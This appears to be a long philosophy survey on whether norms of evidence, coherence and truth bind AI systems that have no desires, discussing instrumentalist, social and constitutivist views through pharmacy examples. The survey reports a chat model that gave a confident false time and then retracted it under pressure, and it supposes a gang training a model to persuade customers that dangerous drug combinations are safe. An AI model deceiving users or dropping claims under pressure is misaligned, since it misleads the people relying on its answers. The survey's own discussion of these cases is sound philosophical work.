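We seldom ask about people's goals before criticizing their beliefs. If a man says that the Apollo 11 landing was a hoax, we call his belief irrational without asking whether the truth would be useful to him, and he can't defend himself by saying that the subject bores him. Sharadin contrasts this with advice in chess. If you tell a player to castle to avoid checkmate in two moves, she can reply that she is sick of the game and would welcome checkmate.

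Worsnip imagines asking someone in July 2022 what reason there is to believe that the pandemic will be over by the next summer. Someone who answers that the thought is comforting has misunderstood the question. Worsnip adds that good evidence usually persuades us without the help of any goal. Many philosophers think that a reason for belief must be something that could move a believer. If they are right, it would be odd for goals to make evidence a reason but play no part in how evidence moves us. Blame may create a similar difficulty for instrumentalism. Dyke (2024), in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the problem of epistemic blame*, argues that we sometimes rightly blame people for their beliefs, and that most forms of instrumentalism have trouble accounting for this.

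Instrumentalists can reply that we would criticize beliefs in the same way if nearly everyone had some goal that the truth served. To test this, we need a case in which people lack such goals. In *Morality and Epistemic Judgement*, a review of Christopher Cowie's book of the same name, Cuneo and Case suggest the passengers on the spaceship in the film *WALL-E*, whose technology lets them satisfy their desires without being rational. They are inclined to think that the passengers still have reason to avoid ignorance and superstition. But the passengers do have desires, and an instrumentalist could say that they will need true beliefs to satisfy them if the ship breaks down.

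This argument from ordinary criticism is weaker for AI. Such criticism developed among people, who nearly all have goals. We also call a satnav wrong without asking whether it has goals, and nobody infers that it has a reason to do better. So users criticizing chatbots in similar terms doesn't show that evidence gives a chatbot reasons.

### Arguing against reasons for belief

Suppose a philosopher argues that there are no reasons for belief. She presumably offers her premises as reasons to believe her conclusion, and so seems to rely on what she denies. Terence Cuneo developed this objection in a 2007 book. Cowie (2014), in *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work*, sets out a version that comes to this:

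1. If the denial is true, there are no epistemic reasons to believe anything.
2. In that case, there is no epistemic reason to believe the denial.
3. The denial is therefore either untrue or something that nobody has an epistemic reason to accept.
4. That is enough for us to reject it.

Cowie replies that a theory can be true even if there is no reason to believe it. For example, Julius Caesar may have had an even number of hairs on the day he died, although nobody has any reason to think so. DiDomenico, in *Toothlessness Is Not a Problem for Normative Realism*, quotes Cuneo's own admission that no plausible argument refutes the denial without assuming what is at issue.

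Cuneo also calls the denial that there are epistemic reasons "polemically toothless", because if it were true, nobody who rejected it would be making a rational mistake. DiDomenico accepts this but doesn't think it shows that the denial is false. A sound argument needs true premises that guarantee its conclusion, and a premise can be true without counting in favour of a belief. Someone who denies that such reasons exist may still want to believe the truth, and can find a sound argument convincing.

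In *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox*, Campbell replies to Cowie that nobody can coherently deny that there are epistemic reasons independent of our goals. Moore's paradox is the absurdity of thinking "It's raining, but I don't believe that it's raining", and it seems similarly absurd to think "The evidence shows that the drugs interact, but there is no reason to believe that they do". But the thought about rain can still be true, so this kind of absurdity may not show that it is false to deny such reasons.

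The self-defeat argument also doesn't count against instrumentalists, who agree that there are epistemic reasons. They can offer their arguments to readers who want to know where these reasons come from, and by the instrumentalists' own theory, those readers have reason to accept a good argument. The self-defeat argument rules out instrumentalism only with the added premise that epistemic reasons can't depend on goals. Richard Rowland's version, which Cowie quotes, includes such a premise, but an instrumentalist will reject it. Without it, the argument has no implications for a system that has no goals.

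### What a system without desires would need

If intrinsicalism is true, an AI system's desires, or lack of them, don't exempt it from following the evidence. A chat model that wants nothing could still have a reason to raise its credence that two drugs interact when it reads a good trial showing that they do. Even if the hospital's agent only wanted to have few flags overruled, it would still have an epistemic reason to hold the credence that the evidence supports.

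If evidence binds every believer, the only remaining question about an AI system is whether it can have reasons for belief. A filing cabinet full of trial reports has no reason to believe what they show. In *Against Evidential Minimalism*, Buckley describes a view on which strong evidence either is a reason for belief or gives rise to one when certain minimal conditions hold, and argues that it has counterexamples even among believers who meet those conditions. It is also hard to say what the conditions should be for AI systems.

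One candidate for what makes these norms binding is having beliefs. The predictor probably fails this condition because it has no settled opinions of its own. The chat model may meet it, and the agent is more likely to. But having beliefs doesn't seem to be enough. Even if the chat model with randomly generated weights has beliefs about the two drugs, no trial or leaflet has ever influenced it, so it is unclear what evidence it could have for them.

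Another possible condition is access to evidence. The predictor, the chat model and the agent can all take in a trial report as text, and the report will affect what they produce. In this weak sense they all have access to evidence, but so does a thermometer, because a patient's temperature affects its reading. A stricter condition would require the system to be able to consult its evidence. The chat model can consult a report that a user has pasted into the conversation, but not the reports it was trained on, which remain only as effects on its weights. (People forget their evidence too, though we might count their apparent memories as evidence.) The agent best meets this condition because it can also open patients' records and search for new trials.

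The third candidate is an ability to respond to evidence *as* evidence. Worsnip points out that people can adopt beliefs, unlike pains, on the basis of reasons. If a reason must also be able to influence the believer, a system can have reasons for belief only if it can believe something because the evidence supports it. A smoke alarm doesn't meet this condition, because although it responds to smoke, which is evidence of fire, it keeps ringing after everyone has seen that the smoke came from toast. By contrast, a pharmacist who raises her credence after reading a trial will lower it if she learns that the researchers invented their data.

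This condition should not require a *concept* of evidence, because that would exclude infants and dogs. It could require only that a system's credences generally change with the strength of the evidence and not with irrelevant things such as the typeface of a report. The predictor responds to evidence about what people will write, which is different from evidence about drugs. It may seem to meet this requirement because it will probably continue the text with more doubt if a retraction notice follows the trial report. But if the next lines come from a forum user who ignores the retraction, the continuation will probably leave out that doubt. The chat model could meet the requirement, but only experiments on how it revises its answers can show whether it does. The same is true of the agent, since a program can fetch a trial report without weighing it.

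The third candidate is the most plausible because it explains why the filing cabinet and the smoke alarm have no reasons for belief. It also allows for partial success. If a system weighed evidence well about common drugs but hardly at all about rare ones, it would be doubtful whether it had reasons for belief about the rare ones.

Weighing new evidence properly doesn't guarantee coherence. Suppose the agent starts with credences of 0.8 that the drugs interact and 0.5 that they don't, and reads a trial whose result is three times as likely if they don't. If it applies Bayes' theorem to each credence separately, the first falls to about 0.57 and the second rises to 0.75. Each change is correct given its starting point, but the two credences now add up to about 1.32, not 1. An intrinsicalist can explain what is wrong here without mentioning goals. If evidential support obeys the laws of probability,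 no body of evidence supports both credences, so at least one of them isn't supported by the agent's evidence.

### Why should evidence have this power?

Cowie and Greenberg object that leaving epistemic norms without any ground "isn't much of an explanation at all". Asked why evidence gives people reasons they don't care about, an intrinsicalist can only say that it does. But instrumentalists also rely on a basic principle, about goals, and Worsnip adds that they need facts about what the evidence supports, which they don't derive from anyone's goals.

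*In defence of instrumentalism about epistemic normativity* (Cowie, 2014) argues that intrinsicalists are committed to an embarrassing coincidence. Following the evidence is useful, and we also have reason to do it, but on their view the reason doesn't depend on the usefulness. An intrinsicalist might answer that truth connects the two, since evidence points to the truth, and a true belief is both useful and worth having for its own sake. Cowie considers responses to his argument and finds them inadequate. The appeal to truth at least reduces the coincidence, though it doesn't explain why the fact that evidence points to the truth should give anyone a reason to follow it.

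Even if the self-defeat argument worked, it wouldn't explain how epistemic reasons can hold for someone who doesn't care about the truth. Cowie compares it with the philosophers W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam's argument that we should accept that mathematical objects such as numbers exist because science can't do without them. Numbers seem to have no causes or effects, and their usefulness to science doesn't make this any less puzzling. Similarly, if we can't do without epistemic reasons, that may be grounds for accepting them, but it doesn't explain how they can apply to such a person.

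It is also hard to say why evidence is binding when other standards aren't. Maguire and Woods compared a correct belief to a correct chess move, which a player may have no reason to make. Worsnip finds a similar comparison, between beliefs and basketball shots, in the work of the philosopher J. Adam Carter, and rejects it by distinguishing correctness from merit. A shot can be successful or skilful, but the basketball doesn't merit being shot, whereas a belief is a response to a claim, which can merit belief.

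He supports this by considering attitudes other than belief. Suppose someone fears, on good evidence, that state legislatures will overturn an election. Her fear makes her miserable and doesn't help her stop them. It would still be very odd to tell her that there is *no reason* to be afraid. If goals can't explain reasons for fear, hope or regret, then we need reasons based on merit anyway, and accepting them for belief too is a small further assumption. This is a good argument against basing every reason on goals. But a critic who doubts that merit gives anyone a reason to believe can raise the same doubt about fear.

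### Trivial truths

Your evidence that grass is green also supports the claim that either grass is green or the moon is made of paper. Any other sentence could replace the second half of that claim, so the same evidence supports endlessly many claims like it. If evidence always gives a reason for belief, we seem to have reasons to fill our minds with useless beliefs.

In the book that Cuneo and Case review, Cowie uses trivial truths to argue that strong evidence doesn't by itself create a genuine reason for belief. Cuneo and Case agree, although they think some epistemic reasons are independent of our desires. They say a reason to believe something depends on whether the belief would contribute to valuable states such as understanding and wisdom, or help avoid bad ones such as ignorance. Trivial beliefs usually do neither. This solves the problem of trivial truths by giving up the claim that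 evidence is enough. It also makes the condition for AI systems harder to meet, because a system would have to be capable of something like understanding or ignorance.

Worsnip discusses a different solution from Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen, an instrumentalist. You did nothing wrong by having no belief about grass and paper moons before you read about them, so your evidence permitted the belief without requiring it. Steglich-Petersen thinks that reasons are considerations that help to make something required. If so, evidence that only permits a belief isn't a reason for it, and instrumentalists don't have to explain why it would be.

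Worsnip answers that reasons can also make something permissible. You are permitted to tap your head simply because nothing forbids it. But if you are permitted to become either an artist or a doctor, that is partly because there are good reasons for each career. Belief is more like choosing a career, because a belief is permissible only if there are reasons for it, and evidence provides those reasons.

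He also thinks that evidence sometimes requires belief. Someone who has never considered a question need not have any attitude to it. Once she considers it, she must believe the claim, disbelieve it or suspend judgement, and if the evidence is decisive, only belief is permissible. This seems the best reply to the problem of trivial truths, since nobody has to consider them. In *Epistemic Oughts and Epistemic Dilemmas*, Simion (2024) defends an account that ties permission more closely to requirement, on which whatever justifies a belief also makes it one we ought to have. She discusses the worry that such accounts would lead to widespread conflicts between epistemic norms.

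People without philosophical training may recognize a similar difference. In Müller and Díaz's first survey on indifference, participants gave an average rating of 6.19 out of 7 to the statement that the character had reasons to believe what she had just learned, and 6.00 to the statement that believing it was appropriate. They gave a lower average rating, 5.50, to the statement that she *ought* to believe it. But all three ratings are high, and Müller and Díaz note that participants could have understood "reasons" in more than one way.

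Worsnip's reply is harder to apply to a language model, because it is unclear which questions a model has considered. A chat model can answer millions of questions that nobody has asked it, and it isn't obviously at fault for having no settled view on them. When a patient asks whether two drugs interact, a pharmacist who considers the question thereby also considers whether they *don't* interact. A model asked the same question may consider the negative one only when another patient asks it, in a separate conversation where the model has no record of its first answer.

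## The view that social practice makes the norms binding

Some philosophers trace epistemic norms to our dependence on what other people tell us. If a pharmacist told one patient that two drugs probably interact, and told another that the chance was about even, the patients could discover the discrepancy and ask her which was right. She would owe them an answer, whether or not she cared about the question.

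### Rules for a community of informants

One social view is a form of instrumentalism that appeals to a community's goals instead of an individual's. Hannon and Woodard, in *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*, start from the fact that nobody can find out everything they need to know alone, so we rely on other people's reports. This exposes us to people who believe carelessly. Someone may settle for weak evidence because the truth is hard to find, or believe something because they want it to be true, and then pass the belief on as information.

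Drawing on the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci, Hannon and Woodard argue that shared rules for forming beliefs let people accept each other's conclusions without checking the evidence. There would be little point in asking other people if we had to check all their evidence ourselves. If two strangers follow the same rules, each can expect the other to draw the conclusion that she would have drawn from the same evidence, so she can accept it. In a community without shared rules, people could trust only the few who seemed to reason as they did.

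People enforce these rules by calling those who break them irrational and no longer trusting them. Most of us also learn to value accuracy for its own sake, and the philosopher Bernard Williams thought the practice depends on this. Someone who cared about the truth only when it benefited them would be an unreliable source at other times.

Hannon and Woodard apply this to Alexei, who finds strong evidence that his wife is having an affair. He knows that if he believed it he would treat her coldly and lose his marriage, so he persuades himself that she is faithful. As with Max and the television finale, his own goals can't easily explain why this is wrong. On the social view, he has broken a rule that serves everyone, and the rule applies to him even when following it would make him miserable.

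However, they don't claim that the rule always gives him a reason. They call a norm *inescapable* if it applies to people whatever they want, and *strongly categorical* if it also gives them a reason whatever they want. They think epistemic norms are inescapable but not strongly categorical. On their view, then, someone can have no reason to follow the evidence even though they ought to, which many philosophers find hard to accept. Like Sharadin and Willoughby, Hannon and Woodard think such people are extremely rare.

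In 2021 Michelle Dyke defended a stronger view, that a community's aims give its members reasons for belief. Her view faces Willoughby's objection that belonging to a community doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to pursue its goals. Hannon and Woodard avoid the objection by giving up the claim about reasons. But a norm that applies to someone without giving her a reason to follow it isn't binding, as with the rule that a guest should wait for the host to eat. For a system without goals, their view may provide only norms of this kind.

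### Blame

Dyke's later argument about blame helps explain why a social account is appealing. If a person's reasons to follow the evidence come only from her own goals, it is unclear why anyone else is entitled to expect her to follow it. Suppose the pharmacist believes on a hunch that two drugs are safe together. If only her own goals count, her mistake is like failing to save for her retirement. Her patients might advise her to be more careful, but they would have no obvious standing to blame her.

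On a common view, people have standing to blame someone only if the failing is their business, in that it affects them or those close to them. *Standing to Epistemically Blame* points out that many of the usual examples of bad belief don't obviously affect anyone else, and tries to explain how people's relationships can still make such beliefs others' business. The collective-goal view suggests another explanation, that a careless believer is a worse source of information for everybody.

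Patients who rely on a chat model clearly have a legitimate interest in its answers, but it is less clear that anyone can blame the model. Hannon and Woodard say that blame often works because people dislike losing the respect and trust of others. They also allow us to criticize someone who doesn't care about truth or approval, so a system without desires may still be open to criticism. But they say that a norm applies to someone when we can appropriately hold that person accountable, and when a thermometer gives a wrong reading, we stop trusting it and get it repaired rather than hold it accountable.

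So far, people treat chat models in much the same way. If patients stop trusting a model, its developer loses customers and may retrain it, so the developer faces the pressure that would make a person more careful.

A community that wants reliable testimony has good reason to demand accuracy from chat models, since a single model may answer far more questions than any pharmacist. That demand could work like a safety standard for vehicles or like a traffic law for drivers. Both make the roads safer, but only the drivers have a duty to comply. The collective-goal view leaves open which comparison fits a model, and therefore whether the model itself has a duty to be accurate.

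### Assertion as a commitment

Another social view, from the philosopher Robert Brandom, starts from what people do when they assert something. He holds that using language means giving and asking for reasons. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) summarizes his account as one in which speakers undertake commitments, recognize what they and others are entitled to claim, and answer to the rest of their community.

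If a pharmacist says that two drugs interact, her patients can ask how she knows, and she should withdraw the claim if she has no answer. She also can't go on to say that the drugs don't interact unless she takes back her first claim. She owes her listeners coherence because she has made a claim to them. Her commitment doesn't depend on what she wants, just as a promise still binds someone who has lost interest in keeping it. This account seems to suit a system without desires, provided that the system can make commitments at all.

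Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, uses Brandom's ideas to argue that language models can learn the meanings of words. He thinks the meaning of a word lies in the norms for using it. People who follow these norms leave patterns in what they write, and a model can infer the norms from the patterns. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus listens to telegraph messages between two people on separate islands and then impersonates one of them. Bender and Koller think the octopus would give itself away if the other islander asked how to fight off a bear with sticks, because it has never connected the word "stick" with any sticks. Gubelmann replies that the octopus could give good advice if it had also listened to two experts on bears.

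But one can infer a norm without being subject to it. An anthropologist can learn what a society requires of a bride's uncle without having to do it. Floridi and colleagues attribute a stronger claim to Gubelmann, that fine-tuning on human feedback brings models into some norm-governed practices. Fine-tuning does resemble such practices, in that raters approve and reject answers much as people praise and criticize one another's claims.

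Floridi and colleagues reply that people use models within a practice, but the models don't participate in it. During fine-tuning, a model doesn't understand a reward as a reason or consider whether to accept it. When it later produces the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", it makes no commitment that it is prepared to defend. They conclude that a model can't literally lie.

This seems right about fine-tuning, but people usually challenge a model's claims in conversation. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) reproduces an exchange that looks like a claim, a challenge and a retraction. A user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo, and it answered 3:47 PM. When the user asked if it was sure, given that it had no access to live data, the model apologized and said it shouldn't have given a time.

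There are two reasons to doubt that the retraction was real. The model might have given up a true and well-supported claim just as readily, in which case it was responding to pressure and not to a reason. The retraction may also have lasted only as long as the conversation. If a pharmacist withdrew a claim in front of one patient and repeated it to the next, we would say she hadn't really withdrawn it. A model with no record of its other conversations routinely does the same.

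Floridi and colleagues go further and say that only conscious agents can make commitments. If so, a model couldn't make commitments unless it was conscious, however well it retracted its claims. A less demanding account might require only that a system keep track of its claims, give its grounds for them and withdraw them when the grounds fail. Engineers could build such a system without settling whether it was conscious. But a defender of this account would have to explain why the system owes anyone a retraction, rather than merely producing one.

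### Judging the answer without judging the mind

DeVilling thinks that language models have no beliefs but that we can still assess what they produce as claims to knowledge. If a model with no access to tracking data tells a customer that her package will arrive on Tuesday, the assertion is unjustified, whatever is going on inside the model.

This approach can reveal faults that a calibration test would miss. DeVilling imagines a model that answers 50 trivia questions with 70% confidence and gets 35 of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but it phrases every answer as "The answer is X", so its users get no warning about the 15 wrong answers. DeVilling would have the model make flat assertions only when its confidence is above 90%, add a qualification between 60% and 80%, and begin with its doubt below 60%. A norm on credences gives no basis for criticizing this model, but the commitment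 view does, because the model's flat assertions invite people to rely on its answers more than its grounds justify.

However, we can assess a map in the same way. If it shows a bridge that isn't there, the map is wrong, but the publisher ought to correct it. Similarly, showing that a model's answer is unjustified doesn't establish who ought to have done better.

### Who answers for the answer?

Floridi and colleagues place the responsibility for a model's output entirely on the people who design, operate and use it. In their example, Alice operates a system, interprets its output, and carries whatever responsibility comes with the claim. This fits a hospital pharmacist who reads a model's answer, accepts it and tells a patient. She has made the claim her own, and the patient can ask her to justify it.

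It fits less well if Alice is the patient. She asked the model because she didn't know whether her drugs interact, and she may have no way to check the answer. She is responsible for what she then tells her sister, but it would be odd to hold her responsible for the answer she received. A company that advertises its model as a source of medical information has invited her to rely on that answer. The company can also do what we expect of someone who has made a false claim, such as investigate the mistake, correct it and compensate the people it harmed.

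The company's responsibility doesn't by itself show that the model has none. A hospital and its junior pharmacist are both responsible for what she tells patients. The pharmacist can respond to a mistake herself by explaining it, apologizing and taking more care next time. But if a model produced an apology, patients would still want to know what the company would change. This may be different for future systems that remember their mistakes and learn from them.

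### What developers and researchers ask for

Developers have started to write down such rules. Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes calibration among its standards of honesty, and OpenAI has a comparable document for its models, the Model Spec.

Loi thinks that models already apply unstated epistemic rules. In an audit of Claude Sonnet 4, he found that the model ended one conversation by endorsing the principle that an argument's strength doesn't depend on who makes it, and another by stressing the importance of considering the source. It didn't explain when each principle applies. He proposes an "epistemic constitution" that would at least cover how to weigh evidence, when sources matter and how to express uncertainty. It would apply to what systems do, whether or not they have beliefs.

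Loi contrasts two ways of writing such a constitution. A "Platonic" one prescribes the correct way to reason and requires systems to ignore who is speaking. He prefers a "Liberal" one, which protects the conditions under which people can reason together. To choose its rules, he adapts a test from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon and asks whether anyone who shares the goal of a cooperative, self-correcting environment for inquiry could reasonably reject a policy. For example, people might tolerate a bias towards one's own side in a debate where opponents argue back, but they could reasonably reject it in a model advising a patient who hears no other view.

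This test applies to people who share a goal. If a model has no goals, it isn't one of them and can neither accept nor reasonably reject a rule. The test could therefore give everyone else a reason to accept a rule for the model without giving the model a reason to follow it.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026) set out three requirements for AI agents that people rely on for knowledge in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. The first is competence, which includes telling established facts apart from inference, opinion and speculation. The second, which they call falsifiability, requires an agent to show what evidence it used, how it weighed conflicting sources and what would invalidate its conclusion. The third is to behave as an intellectually virtuous person would, by being truthful, admitting the limits of its knowledge and revising its views.

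The second requirement closely resembles Brandom's idea that a speaker must be ready to give reasons. But Marchal and colleagues ask only for the behaviour. In their view, an agent that reliably acts in these ways serves the same function as a virtuous person, whatever its internal states. They also say that present agents don't seek truth for its own sake. For example, an agent may check that a citation exists because its training rewards factual answers. Human experts are trustworthy partly because of peer review and penalties for dishonesty, and Marchal and colleagues want similar institutions around AI.

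They also note that societies have no single set of epistemic goals, and that standards of evidence and authority differ between cultures. This is a difficulty for the collective-goal view, because people in many countries may use the same chatbot. Hannon and Woodard can reply that nearly all human communities need accurate testimony. That reply works for the question of whether two drugs interact, but it may not settle how much weight a model should give to a traditional healer's account of those drugs.

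### The force of a written rule

People can use a developer's written rule to check a model's answers. The public can also learn from it what the company is trying to build, so users can complain to the company when the model falls short. When developers use written principles to train a model, as Anthropic has done, the rule becomes one of the causes of the model's behavior.

None of this gives the model a reason to comply. Breeders can make a dog gentle by following a written standard for the breed, but the standard doesn't give the dog a reason to be gentle. Unlike the dog, a language model can take in the text of the rule and cite it. But unless the model also has a goal that obeying would serve, the rule applies to it only as a rule of etiquette would, without giving it a reason to obey. The company is in a different position because it published the rule and people rely on it.

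### The three systems as informants

The predictor produces text without asserting it to anyone, much as a writer produces dialogue for many characters, so its credences of 0.8 and 0.5 don't break any rule of testimony. If somebody published one of its continuations as medical advice, that person would be making the claim.

The chat model does serve as an informant, so a community that wants reliable testimony can object when the model gives two patients conflicting answers about the drugs. On the commitment view, it matters whether the same speaker gave both answers. Two pharmacists who disagree haven't contradicted themselves, and one could treat two conversations with no shared memory as two speakers. But both patients were using the same company's product, and the company can't vouch for both answers.

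The agent's verdicts go into records that the hospital's staff rely on. When it both flags and clears the same pair of drugs, a pharmacist can ask which verdict stands and why. If the agent can show her the trial it relied on, withdraw the wrong verdict and apply the correction in later cases, it does much of what we expect from a colleague. Floridi and colleagues would still hold people responsible for both verdicts.

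Suppose the engineers raise the threshold for clearing a pair from 0.5 to 0.6. The agent will then flag this pair and never clear it, so nobody will receive contradictory verdicts. Its credences will still add up to 1.3, but there is no objection to them on the commitment view. They are still open to criticism on the collective-goal view, because a source with incoherent beliefs may mislead someone on the next question.

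## The view that the norms have no binding force

If the hospital's agent both flags and clears a pair of drugs, patients may come to harm, so somebody has a good reason to correct it. Some philosophers think that reasons to hold true or coherent beliefs are always ordinary reasons like this one. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, agrees that people often ought to pursue the truth but denies that anything about belief itself explains why.

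### Truth and ordinary values

Papineau traces every valid prescription about belief to moral, personal or perhaps aesthetic value. Doctors have a moral duty to learn how to cure diseases. A Tottenham Hotspur supporter has a personal reason to know the team's fixtures, and a historian may value the truth about some period for its own sake. These cases don't call for a special kind of norm, just as our moral duty to drive carefully doesn't call for a separate "automotive normativity".

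This view resembles instrumentalism, but Papineau bases prescriptions on what is valuable, whether or not anyone has adopted it as a goal. On his view, for example, a doctor who has lost interest in her patients still ought to get her facts right.

Papineau rejects the obvious objection that believing a falsehood is always wrong, even when nothing depends on it. He thinks he would do nothing wrong by holding a false belief about how many blades of grass are on his lawn and keeping it to himself. He also describes John, who has an untreatable cancer that runs in his family. John feels well, assumes he is healthy and never takes the simple test that would show otherwise. Papineau sees no fault in John's false belief, because it spares him distress and makes no practical difference to anyone.

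Most people would call John's belief unjustified, and so would Papineau. But he thinks the word presupposes that avoiding error is worthwhile, much as "best move" presupposes that winning at chess is worthwhile. When avoiding error has no value, we can still call a belief unjustified, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to do anything about it.

He also asks how a purely epistemic reason could be weighed against other reasons. If John has such a reason to take the test, how much distress would it outweigh? Or suppose the agent's credences about two drugs add up to 1.3, no doctor would ever prescribe the drugs together, and correcting the credences would cost £10,000. If we set aside any danger to patients and any effect on the agent's other work, it is hard to say why the hospital should spend anything on the correction.

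One could reply that John's distress never competes with evidence, because it bears on whether to take the test and not on what to believe. Papineau acknowledges that his examples concern which evidence to gather, not whether to follow evidence one already has. He grants, for the sake of argument, that people can't help being sensitive to the evidence they have, but he denies that this gives them a reason to follow it. Suppose someone would win a valuable bet by not blinking, and blinking wouldn't protect her from any harm. She will still blink when something moves quickly towards her eye, but it doesn't follow that she ought to.

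An AI system may not have even this reflex. Its developers could train it to keep a credence of 0.8 whatever it reads. So, at least for AI, a defender of the evidence norm can't argue that believers are unable to avoid following it.

### A norm that requires a false belief

In *Should You Believe the Truth?*, Carr argues that every precise version of the norm "believe all and only truths" has unacceptable results. The problem would remain even for a believer with unlimited memory and intelligence, because some truths are about what the believer does *not* believe.

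Her argument can be applied to the two drugs. Suppose that they interact, and that a chat model with beliefs has no opinion on whether they do. Both of these claims are then true:

- The drugs interact.
- The model doesn't believe that the drugs interact.

Suppose that two drugs interact and that a model does not believe they do. If the model ought to believe every truth, it ought to believe both of these claims. But if it believed that the drugs interact, its belief that it had no such belief would be false. The norm would therefore require a false belief, even though it was supposed to rule out false beliefs.

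Carr objects to a natural repair of the norm, on which we ought to believe whatever we would believe if we knew everything. Carr argues that knowing everything would change other facts about us. For example, you would know how to cure cancer. If you would then share the cure, you would believe that you were going to do so, and the repaired norm requires you to believe this now, when it is false. If you would instead keep the cure secret, the norm requires you to believe that you are letting people die needlessly.

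A norm that requires only the most accurate beliefs possible doesn't help, because it can require incoherence. Suppose we hold fixed that the drugs interact and that the model doesn't believe they do. The most accurate attitude the model can then have to the claim that they interact is to suspend judgement. But it can still be perfectly accurate about the claim that they don't interact, by rejecting it. The norm would therefore require the model to reject "they don't interact" while suspending judgement on "they interact".

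A norm that only forbids false beliefs avoids these results. But a model could satisfy it by having no beliefs at all, and forming any belief would risk violating the norm without helping the model comply with it.

Carr's conclusion is narrower than Papineau's. She thinks true beliefs are valuable, and she leaves room for norms about what to believe on limited evidence. Her argument challenges the idea that a believer *ought* to believe the truth, but it might not undermine the norms of coherence and revision. One could restrict the truth norm to claims unrelated to the believer's own beliefs. Carr accepts this restriction for some purposes, such as the philosophy of science, but not for judging how rational someone is overall. The restricted norm might be adequate for a system that holds credences only about drugs.

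### Can the aim of belief give anyone a reason?

Côté-Bouchard has also argued that constitutivists can't use the claim that belief aims at truth to explain why we should comply with epistemic norms, whatever they mean by "aims".

Constitutivists might mean that truth is the function of belief. They would then need to show that there is always a reason to have properly functioning beliefs. People have reason to want a healthy liver because liver disease causes suffering and death, not because livers are for filtering blood. If constitutivists say that we should have properly functioning beliefs because true beliefs are valuable, the reason comes from that value rather than from the nature of belief.

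They might mean that people always want or intend to believe the truth when they form beliefs. But someone who has recorded a football match and is trying not to learn the score will believe it as soon as he sees it in another passenger's newspaper.

Constitutivists might instead mean that a truth norm is part of what belief is. Sudoku has rules of this kind, which make it incorrect to write the same number twice in a column. But a person may have no reason to avoid doing so, and Côté-Bouchard thinks we can also ask whether a person has any reason to avoid incorrect beliefs. If constitutivists answer that "correct", when applied to belief, already implies a reason, they have assumed what they set out to explain.

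Even if training can give a system a function, the system may have no reason to fulfil it. Suppose a gang sells counterfeit pills online and trains a language model to persuade customers that dangerous combinations are safe. The gang rewards messages that convince test readers and penalizes messages that make them suspicious. If training gives systems functions, this model's function is to deceive people. It works properly when a customer believes it and malfunctions when it admits that a combination is dangerous. But it would be absurd to conclude that the model has a reason to deceive the next customer.

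Someone could say that the model does have a reason to deceive the customer, but that the customer's safety far outweighs it. But then the gang could create a reason to deceive people just by training a model to do it. Côté-Bouchard makes a similar point about hired killers. If the purpose of an activity gave everyone who took part a reason to pursue it, a person could acquire a reason to murder by becoming a hired killer.

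A better reply distinguishes the model's messages from its beliefs. The model may need accurate information about drugs to deceive customers reliably, so its beliefs might have the function of tracking the truth even though its messages have the function of hiding it. A defender could say that only the function of its beliefs gives it reasons. But the same training produced both functions, so if only one of them gives the model reasons, something besides function must explain the difference.

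Papineau reaches the same conclusion about biological functions. Evolution selected some human hormones because they make people act aggressively in competitive situations, but it doesn't follow that people ought to act that way.

### Why be a believer?

Some philosophers, including Christine Korsgaard, try to derive moral and practical reasons from what it is to be an agent. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, challenges this strategy by imagining someone who doesn't care about being an agent. When we tell him that all agents must have a certain aim, he replies that he is happy to be a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks that aim. Unless he has a reason to be an agent, we seem to have told him only how we use the word "agent".

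In *Epistemic Schmagency?*, Flowerree applies the challenge to belief. Her character Alex learns from psychologists that people who overrate themselves and their prospects tend to be happier and more successful. If someone tells Alex that beliefs ought to be true, she can reply that she would rather be a "schmeliever" and judge her prospects too favourably.

Papineau imagines a community of schmelievers. They have states that come from perception, track the world and guide action just as our beliefs do, but they recognize no general requirement that these states be true. They have the same moral reasons as we do to avoid mistakes that would hurt someone, but Papineau thinks they do nothing wrong by being mistaken when nothing of value is at stake.

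Language models might already be schmelievers, with only what Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs. If truth is part of the nature of belief but not of quasi-belief, constitutivists would have to say that the truth norm applies only to models with real beliefs. But a patient asking about two drugs needs the same accuracy whether the model has real beliefs or quasi-beliefs.

Developers also face a practical version of Alex's choice. They can build a model whose estimates follow the evidence, or one whose estimates lean towards what customers want to hear. They have good reasons to build the more accurate model, but the fact that its states would better fit the definition of belief isn't one of them.

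### Is there a way out of the challenge?

One reply to Enoch is that we can't stop having beliefs the way we can stop playing chess, because we would cease to be agents. Horst rejects this reply, although he defends constitutivism (*In Defense of Constitutivism About Epistemic Normativity*). He imagines a creature that has to play chess all its life, but could still take a bribe and lose a game on purpose without being any less skilful. Flowerree makes a similar point about Sam, who can't get rid of his paranoid thoughts about the postal service. The thoughts may be excellent examples of paranoia, but Sam has no reason to keep them that way.

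Horst thinks the important difference between belief and chess is what counts as competence. A father who sees how to checkmate his young son may choose a worse move to keep the boy interested, and this doesn't count against his skill. But someone who has clear evidence that her partner is cheating and refuses to believe it is to that extent a less competent believer, whatever her motives. Horst concludes that competent believers respond to evidence unconditionally. He adds that a sufficient reason for belief just is something that would lead a competent believer who had it to respond by believing.

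This proposal is attractive for AI because it doesn't mention desires. But a sceptic can ask why anyone should be a competent believer. Sam might become more suspicious every time a post van passes, regardless of his desires, and the vans still wouldn't give him good reasons for suspicion. Horst can answer that Sam is not responding to evidence that his suspicions are true. But that answer relies on a special link between evidence and reasons, and Papineau denies that this link exists when nothing of value is at stake.

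Hanson (2025), in *How to Be an Epistemic Constitutivist (Without Being a Moral Constitutivist)*, argues that Enoch's challenge fails when applied to belief. In her example, you idly notice that everyone leaving a convention centre has a dog. If you don't care, you do nothing wrong by forming no belief about whether the next person will have one. But losing interest in a subject doesn't make it all right to believe a contradiction about it.

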